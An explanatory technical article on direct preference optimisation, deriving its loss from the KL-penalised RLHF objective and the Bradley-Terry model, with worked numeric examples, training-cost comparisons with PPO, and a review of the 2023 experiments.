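# Direct preference optimisation and other ways to train on preferences without a reward model, and why they need access to the weights

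## The standard way to train a language model on human preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method at the time. RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO leaves out the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods change the language model's weights, the numbers inside it, so only someone who can change those weights can use either method.

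DPO caught on within months. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates its breakthrough to Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models released from the autumn of 2023. It still makes sense to explain RLHF first, because DPO uses the same data and objective and changes only how the model is trained.

### Policies, weights and gradient steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. To produce an answer, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the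 action. One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, so that the policy π(y | x) assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x.

That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the text before it. For a long answer the product is minute, so programs work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

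Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.1. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39. They add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1, which is the log-probability of the answer.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model that turn text into probabilities. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training changes the weights in small steps. A developer first chooses a loss, a single number that is low when the model does well on some examples. A forward pass runs the examples through the model and calculates the loss. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One gradient step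 moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. All answers to all prompts depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one answer more likely also shifts the probabilities of other answers, including ones that weren't in the examples.

Only someone with access to the weights can take such a step. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and change them. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives customers access only through an interface. A model is frozen when its weights are kept fixed, whether or not outsiders can read them. A closed model is normally frozen from the customer's side even while its provider continues to train it, and developers often freeze a copy of a model they could change.

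### Example answers, then comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

A model trained only on web text does little but continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", in Lambert's example, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first for that reason. The contractors wrote good answers, and the team assembled about 13,000 training prompts. The loss was the negative log-probability of the written answers, so each gradient step made those answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues went through this data 16 times. The model was already overfitting after the first pass,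 and its loss on held-out examples was getting worse, but they continued because further passes still improved human ratings of its output. Evidently, a model can get better at writing its own answers while giving lower probability to good answers written by other people.

Training a model to imitate good written answers is limited by how expensive those answers are. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A comparison also includes an answer to avoid, which a demonstration lacks. The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. For InstructGPT, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, mostly samples from the SFT model, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The team collected rankings for 33,000 prompts.

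The labels are noisy. Two labellers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that the data reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. Both problems apply to any method that trains on such pairs, with or without a reward model.

### Turning comparisons into scores

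A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer with a small one that reads the network's internal state at the final token. The labels contain no numbers, however, only choices, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

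$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal rewards, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 1 the better answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 about 88%.

The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their contractors' written answers averaged zero. The derivation of DPO depends on this freedom to shift rewards. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, the gaps add, so the formula predicts that A beats C in 88%. It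 cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems fair.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong order. This is 27% in the first case and 73% in the second, so misordered pairs move the weights most.

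When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one update. They used reward models with 6 billion weights even for the policy with 175 billion, both to save computation and because training at the larger size could be unstable. In a test that split the labellers into groups, the reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and about 70% of the choices of the others, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

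### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The last stage needs prompts but no further human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely.

Left to itself, this loop goes wrong. The reward model learned from answers like those of the SFT model and is accurate only in their neighbourhood, so a policy that wanders far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective as

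$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and answers y sampled from the policy, whose weights are θ. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the policy's probability for each answer divided by the reference model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and it grows when the policy often produces answers to which the reference model assigns low probability.

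The setting beta (β) controls the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a larger beta keeps the policy closer to it. If the policy gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference model gives it, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so at a beta of 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could learn to give only one high-scoring answer to each prompt. According to Lambert, many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

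Ordinary gradient steps cannot maximise this objective directly, because the reward depends on sampled text and sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the log-probability of the sampled answer, raising it if the reward was higher than expected and lowering it if the reward was lower. The expected reward comes from a value model, another network that predicts from a partial answer how much reward will follow. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the advantage.

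Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch of samples. PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, and stops pushing the probability further once this ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push after it has become 20% more likely. This limit applies to changes since the last batch was sampled, whereas the separate KL penalty restrains changes since the start of the whole stage.

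The results made the method well known. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. Scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in updates on the kind of text used in the original training.

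### What the pipeline costs

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four models as the minimum for PPO in this setting.

| Model | Job during training | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, or actor | Generates the answers; the model that developers want in the end | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No |
| Value model, or critic | Predicts reward from unfinished answers | Yes |

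At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and four of them take up 56. *HybridFlow* (2024) notes that the two frozen models need little memory beyond their weights, because they run only forward passes. The two models in training also need memory for gradients and for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. *ReaL* (2024) counts six operations in each round: the policy generates answers, the other three models each process them, and then the policy and the value model are each trained. A typical run repeats this hundreds of times, according to *OPPO* (2025).

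Generation is hard to run efficiently. A model can process an existing answer in one forward pass because all the tokens are already there. To write an answer of 400 tokens, it needs about 400 passes in sequence, and the processors spend much of that time fetching data from memory. Answers also differ in length. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at a million real chatbot conversations and found a median answer of 378 tokens, with one answer in twenty longer than 1,373. The short answers in a batch finish early, leaving much of the hardware's capacity unused while the few long ones finish. In one of their measurements, a copy of the model with 24 answers in progress produced 1,453 tokens per second, and a copy with a single answer left produced 103.

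Estimates of how much training time goes to generation vary. *OpenRLHF* (2024) put it at 80% for a model with 7 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues put it above 68%. Both propose ways to speed up generation, so their test cases may exaggerate the problem. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) timed a PPO step at 582 seconds, of which generation took 181, the policy's update 160 and the value model's update 151. Keeping an already trained value model frozen cut the step to 421 seconds and saved 9.4 gigabytes on each processor. On these figures, training the value model takes nearly as long as generation. Generation takes a larger share with reasoning models because their answers are long, which Lambert puts at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens.

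Some developers have simplified parts of the pipeline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average score in place of the value model's prediction. That removes one of the four models, but GRPO still requires a source of rewards and fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to remove the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the sampling inside the training loop.

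## How direct preference optimisation replaces the reward model

PPO works towards the penalised objective by trial and error, but the objective also has an exact solution on paper, which is a formula for the best policy. Researchers knew this formula before 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which any given policy would be the best one. A language model can therefore serve as its own reward model, and developers can train it on preference pairs with the same loss they would use to fit a separate reward model.

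In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert divides the derivation into four steps: solve the objective for the best policy, rearrange the solution to get the reward, put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, and obtain the loss. The algebra uses only logarithms and one standard fact about the KL divergence.

### A formula for the best policy

For any one prompt x, the KL penalty is an average over the policy's answers, just as the reward term is, so both fit under one average:

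$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Since r/β is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

This would be the KL divergence between the policy and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one yet, because its values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing each value by their total fixes that. The total is the normaliser, also known as the partition function:

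$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The expression to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The normaliser $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward, beta and the reference model, but not on the policy, so we only need to minimise the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

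Suppose that a model can give only three answers to some prompt, A, B and C, and that beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Total | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

Answer C goes from the least likely to the most likely. B has a higher reward than A, but its probability hardly changes because its factor of 2.718 is close to Z. The change in an answer's probability depends on how its factor compares with Z, which is the average factor over everything the reference model might say.

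This policy scores higher than the obvious alternatives. Its average reward is 1.35 and its KL penalty is 0.32, which leaves 1.03. The unchanged reference model has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.70. A policy that always gives answer C gets the full 2 points, but its penalty is 1.61, which leaves 0.39, less than the reference model's score. The best policy gives C a probability of 0.80 with a beta of 0.5, and only 0.26 with a beta of 5.

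A year before DPO, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula can also be read as a Bayesian update. Such an update multiplies a prior belief by the weight of new evidence and rescales the result to give an updated belief. Here the reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Korbak and colleagues also point out that without the penalty, the best policy would collapse onto one answer even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

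### Why nobody can compute the normaliser

The formula gives probabilities, but someone still has to train a network to reproduce them. With a reward model and a value for Z, this would be a simple regression, in which one computes the target probability of each answer and adjusts the weights until the network matches it. But Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of exactly 100 tokens.

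Z is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers drawn from the reference model, so a developer could in principle estimate it by drawing some answers, scoring them and taking the mean. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) showed in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that this can take an impractical number of samples when beta is small. At a beta of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's contribution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a few rare, excellent answers dominate the average. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all of Z comes from answers about ten standard deviations above the mean, and scores at least that high turn up about once in 10^23 draws. The paper puts the number of samples needed for a usable estimate at more than 10^40 for each prompt. Real rewards need not follow a normal distribution so far out, so the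 exact figure means little, but any distribution with a long upper tail causes the same problem when beta is small.

Matrenok and colleagues propose making Z computable by changing the reward. Their method replaces an answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Those shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores look like, so Z equals $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. Developers can then train on single scored answers, but the best policy for the new reward generally differs from the best policy for the old one. DPO keeps the original reward and removes Z in another way.

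### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratio is log(0.179/0.5), or −1.027, for answer A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. Adding the logarithm of Z, which is 1.027, to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

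Someone who had the two models but not Z could not recover those three rewards. They could still recover the gaps between them, since B's log-ratio exceeds A's by 1 and C's exceeds B's by 1. The gaps are all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h(y_1) - h(y_2) \,] \big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

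For C against A, the difference between the log-ratios is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. The original rewards give the same figure.

The normaliser Z cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. If the comparison were between how well two answers suited two different prompts, two different normalisers would remain in the equation. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z also cancels when more than two answers are compared at once, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. Lambert notes that developers use this version far less.

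### A classification loss on the policy

So far the equations describe a policy that is already the best one for some reward. To get a training method, Rafailov and colleagues replaced π* with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. This is legitimate because every policy is the best policy for some reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

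This quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and negative for answers that training has made less likely. The question for training is whether the implicit reward predicts the labellers' choices, and the usual reward-model loss measures exactly that. Putting the implicit reward into it, and grouping the terms by model, gives the DPO loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

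$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* uses the loss of an ordinary classifier that predicts which of two answers a labeller preferred. Unusually, the classifier's weights are the language model's own, so improving the classifier changes what the language model writes.

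At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both answers in every pair have an implicit reward of zero. The implied probability of each preference is 0.5, and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.693. If labellers compare answers C and A many times and prefer C in 88% of cases, the average loss on these comparisons falls as C's implicit reward rises above A's, and reaches a minimum of 0.365 when the gap is 2. Beyond that point, widening the gap raises the loss on the 12% of labels that favour A by more than it lowers the loss on the other 88%. If labellers also prefer B to A and C to B in 73% of cases each, the best-fitting gap for each of these two pairs is 1.

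Those gaps determine the whole policy, because the probabilities of A, B and C must also add up to 1. Only 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 satisfy both conditions. The developer has found the best policy without knowing the rewards or Z. The language model still normalises the probabilities. Its output layer makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 at every position, so the probabilities of whole answers also add up to 1. A sum over 50,000 tokens at each step is easy, unlike a sum over 10^470 answers.

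A program runs both answers through the policy, adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and does the same with the reference model. The loss depends only on these four sums and beta, and takes a few lines of code. A backward pass then computes a gradient that raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summaries, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth.

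### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

A separate reward model can output any number for any answer, whereas the implicit reward has to be a log-ratio between two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, requiring this form involves no loss of generality.

They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. They also have the same best policy. If answers A, B and C had rewards of 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2, each entry in the fourth column of the table would be multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148. Z would grow by the same factor, so dividing by Z would give the same policy.

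According to the theorem, every family of equivalent rewards contains a member with the form of an implicit reward for some policy π, and Rafailov and colleagues also show that this member is unique. In the example it is −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, the version of the rewards for which Z equals 1. Searching over policies with the DPO loss therefore covers every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could express. With the same data, this search leads to the same policy as fitting an unrestricted reward model and then solving the penalised objective exactly.

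The proof assumes that beta is above zero and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is very small. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities are common. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that the best policy might not be one that the network can represent.

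Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem describes only the optimal policy, not the training that leads to it. PPO reduces the reward of every answer it samples by a penalty for drift. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, and Raheja and Pochhi observe that its KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training. A run that stops early or fits noise in a small dataset is therefore not guaranteed to reach the best compromise between reward and drift.

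DPO also has the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry formula. If labellers belong to groups with different tastes, pairwise choices are not enough to identify the groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that this requires rankings of at least three answers.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO removes the separate reward model and the value model. It also removes generation, one of PPO's largest uses of compute, from the training loop, because DPO trains on existing answers.

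DPO needs the same preference pairs as RLHF, so somebody still has to generate the answers and label them beforehand. Like RLHF, it normally follows supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that produced the answers as the reference model. When that model is unavailable, as is often the case with public datasets, they first fine-tune their own model on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference model, so that it has at least been trained on text of that kind.

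The method still uses the reference model, but does not have to keep it in memory. The reference model's weights are fixed, so its log-probability for each answer in the dataset is fixed too. Lambert recommends computing these log-probabilities once, before training, and storing them, which halves peak memory use. Training then uses only one model, compared with PPO's four.

DPO still yields a reward function, which Lambert says people often overlook because DPO appears to train only the policy. After training, anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can score any answer to any prompt by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for that answer from the trained model's and multiplying by beta.

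### Earlier methods without reinforcement learning

Two methods for training on preferences without reinforcement learning appeared shortly before DPO, in April and May 2023. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered several answers to each prompt, from sources that included people and the model itself, and ranked them. They computed the model's average log-probability per token for each answer. Their loss penalises every pair in which the lower-ranked answer has the higher average, and a second term trains the model to imitate the top-ranked answer. The method needed about 30 more lines of code than supervised fine-tuning. In a human evaluation against PPO on dialogue, it won 27 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 48.

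Yuan and colleagues used a reward model to rank the answers in their RRHF experiments. Human rankings would also have worked, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classes RRHF as a method that drops reinforcement learning and keeps the reward model.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came closer to DPO. One version of their method trains directly on human preference pairs, with the loss

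$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)$$

The left-hand term is zero once the log-probability of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The right-hand term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on a good answer $y_s$, weighted by λ. It keeps the model near its starting point without a reference model.

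The three-answer example shows how this differs from DPO. At the best policy, the log-probabilities of C and A differ by 1.08, which satisfies the margin, but those of C and B differ by only 0.59, so the margin term would keep pushing them apart. The margin is the same however strong the preference is, and it ignores how likely each answer was at the start. DPO's log-ratios take the starting probabilities into account, and the label frequencies determine the gaps between those ratios, so its loss has the RLHF solution as its minimum.

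Zhao and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a policy of 770 million weights and a larger ranking model as the judge. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy beat human-written summaries in 45% of comparisons. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone raised this to 52%, and the direct version of SLiC-HF raised it to 83%. This suggests that most of the gain came from learning what to avoid. But the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. To get the 83%, Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose when to stop training, so even the direct version relied on a scoring model.

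Another version of SLiC-HF used the ranking model to label fresh samples from the policy. In 66% of comparisons, human raters preferred its summaries to those of an OpenAI model with 6 billion weights trained with PPO. Its summaries were slightly longer, and much of the advantage disappeared when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length. Lambert attributes the limited uptake of SLiC-HF to a mixture of luck and effectiveness.

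### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. The film reviews allowed the cleanest measurement because an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. GPT-2-large received the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs, which made 150,000 pairs.

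Since they had the true reward, they could plot each policy's average reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods at various settings, and tested the policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even outperforming a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of those of a learned reward model.

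PPO with the true scores was maximising the quantity shown in the plot, so a perfect run would have matched or beaten everything else on it. The gap between PPO and DPO therefore measures how far PPO fell short of its optimum in these runs, which depends on the code and the tuning. The test also favoured DPO because the classifier's labels had none of the noise found in human labels.

For summaries, the team used Reddit posts and human comparisons from an earlier OpenAI project. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the program always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could drop as low as that of plain GPT-J,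 while DPO's dropped much less. Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned beta, so DPO may do better with more tuning.

A lead of 4 points is small, and the judge, GPT-4, was a language model. To check its judgments, the team asked 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, to compare summaries from three sources with PPO's summaries at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two different prompts.

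| Summaries compared with PPO's at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to GPT-4, told to favour concise summaries | Win rate according to GPT-4, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

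With 272 judgements, the 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so people probably did prefer DPO's summaries, but perhaps only slightly. When GPT-4 was the judge, DPO narrowly beat PPO with one prompt and narrowly lost with the other. Rafailov and colleagues used the prompt about concision for their main results, because GPT-4 otherwise chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. On the comparison between DPO and PPO, GPT-4's choices with this prompt matched a volunteer's about as often (67% of the time) as two volunteers' choices matched each other (65%).

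The team also tested how well the models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat those in the dataset in 36% of comparisons and PPO's did so in 26%. At temperature 0.25, DPO won 31% and PPO won 23%. DPO kept its lead on unfamiliar text even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. Both methods lost most of their comparisons, so the result is more informative about their relative standing than about the quality of their summaries.

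The dialogue experiment provides the least evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The team trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations. They found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available model trained with PPO on the same data beat the plain version of Pythia. As a substitute for PPO, they generated 128 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose the best. DPO matched or exceeded this procedure, which requires much more computation, and was the only computationally practical method to beat the preferred answers in the dataset.

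GPT-4 was the judge here too, and it misjudged one of the published examples. Asked for the sum of 7 and 2, the DPO model answered 9 and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, which was 11, and described it as correct.

None of these models had more than 6 billion weights, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. Developers have since trained larger models with DPO, after discovering that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion weights, among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Lambert also cites several later comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO, the opposite of the 2023 result.

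## What a DPO update does to the probabilities of answers

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what each training step does to the two answers in a pair. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues write it as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big]$$

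The first term in the brackets pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up, and the second pushes the rejected answer's down. The weight scales both pushes and equals the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong order, as in training a separate reward model.

The weight depends on the margin, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 2 the weight is 0.12, and at −2 it is 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. One likely reason is that a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, so updates with a constant weight would keep lowering the log-probabilities of rejected answers.

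The margin measures change since the start of training, so a pair can have a positive margin while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with a beta of 1. The reference model makes the rejected answer 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a difference of 3 in log-probability. Training cuts the difference to 1, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely, but the margin is now 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12. In their run with Llama-3-8B, the DPO-trained model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 55.9% of held-out pairs.

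They regard this as a defect and propose a different loss, but it also follows from the RLHF objective, whose best policy is a compromise between maximising the reward and staying close to the reference model. The 55.9% is also partly due to length, because longer answers have lower total probabilities.

### What beta changes

Beta appears twice in the gradient. It is a factor in front, where it scales every step equally. Common training algorithms such as Adam largely cancel that effect, because they divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Beta matters more inside the weight given to each pair, where it determines how far the model has to move before that pair has little effect on the update.

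The weight reaches 0.12 when the gap between the two log-ratios is 2/β. With a beta of 0.5 the gap is 4, so training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by 55. With a beta of 0.1 the gap is 20 and the factor is 485 million. For a preferred answer of 200 tokens, that requires the probability of each token to rise by only about 10%, even if the probability of the rejected answer doesn't change. With a beta of 0.01 the gap is 200. The pushes therefore fade much later with a small beta than with a large one.

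Rafailov and colleagues tried beta values from 0.05 to 5 in their film-review experiment. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1. Each of these runs used one beta for the whole dataset. *SP^2DPO* (2026) argues that beta should vary from pair to pair, according to what the preference is about and how reliable it is.

### The loss constrains only the gap

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that the log-probabilities of two answers change as follows.

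| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −42 | −2 |
| Rejected answer | −41 | −51 | −10 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | |

The gap between the log-ratios is −2 − (−10) = 8, the margin is 0.8, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. This is good progress by the measure DPO optimises, but the preferred answer is now only 0.14 times as likely as before. If its log-probability had risen from −40 to −32 while the rejected answer stayed at −41, the loss would be the same and the preferred answer would be about 3,000 times as likely as before.

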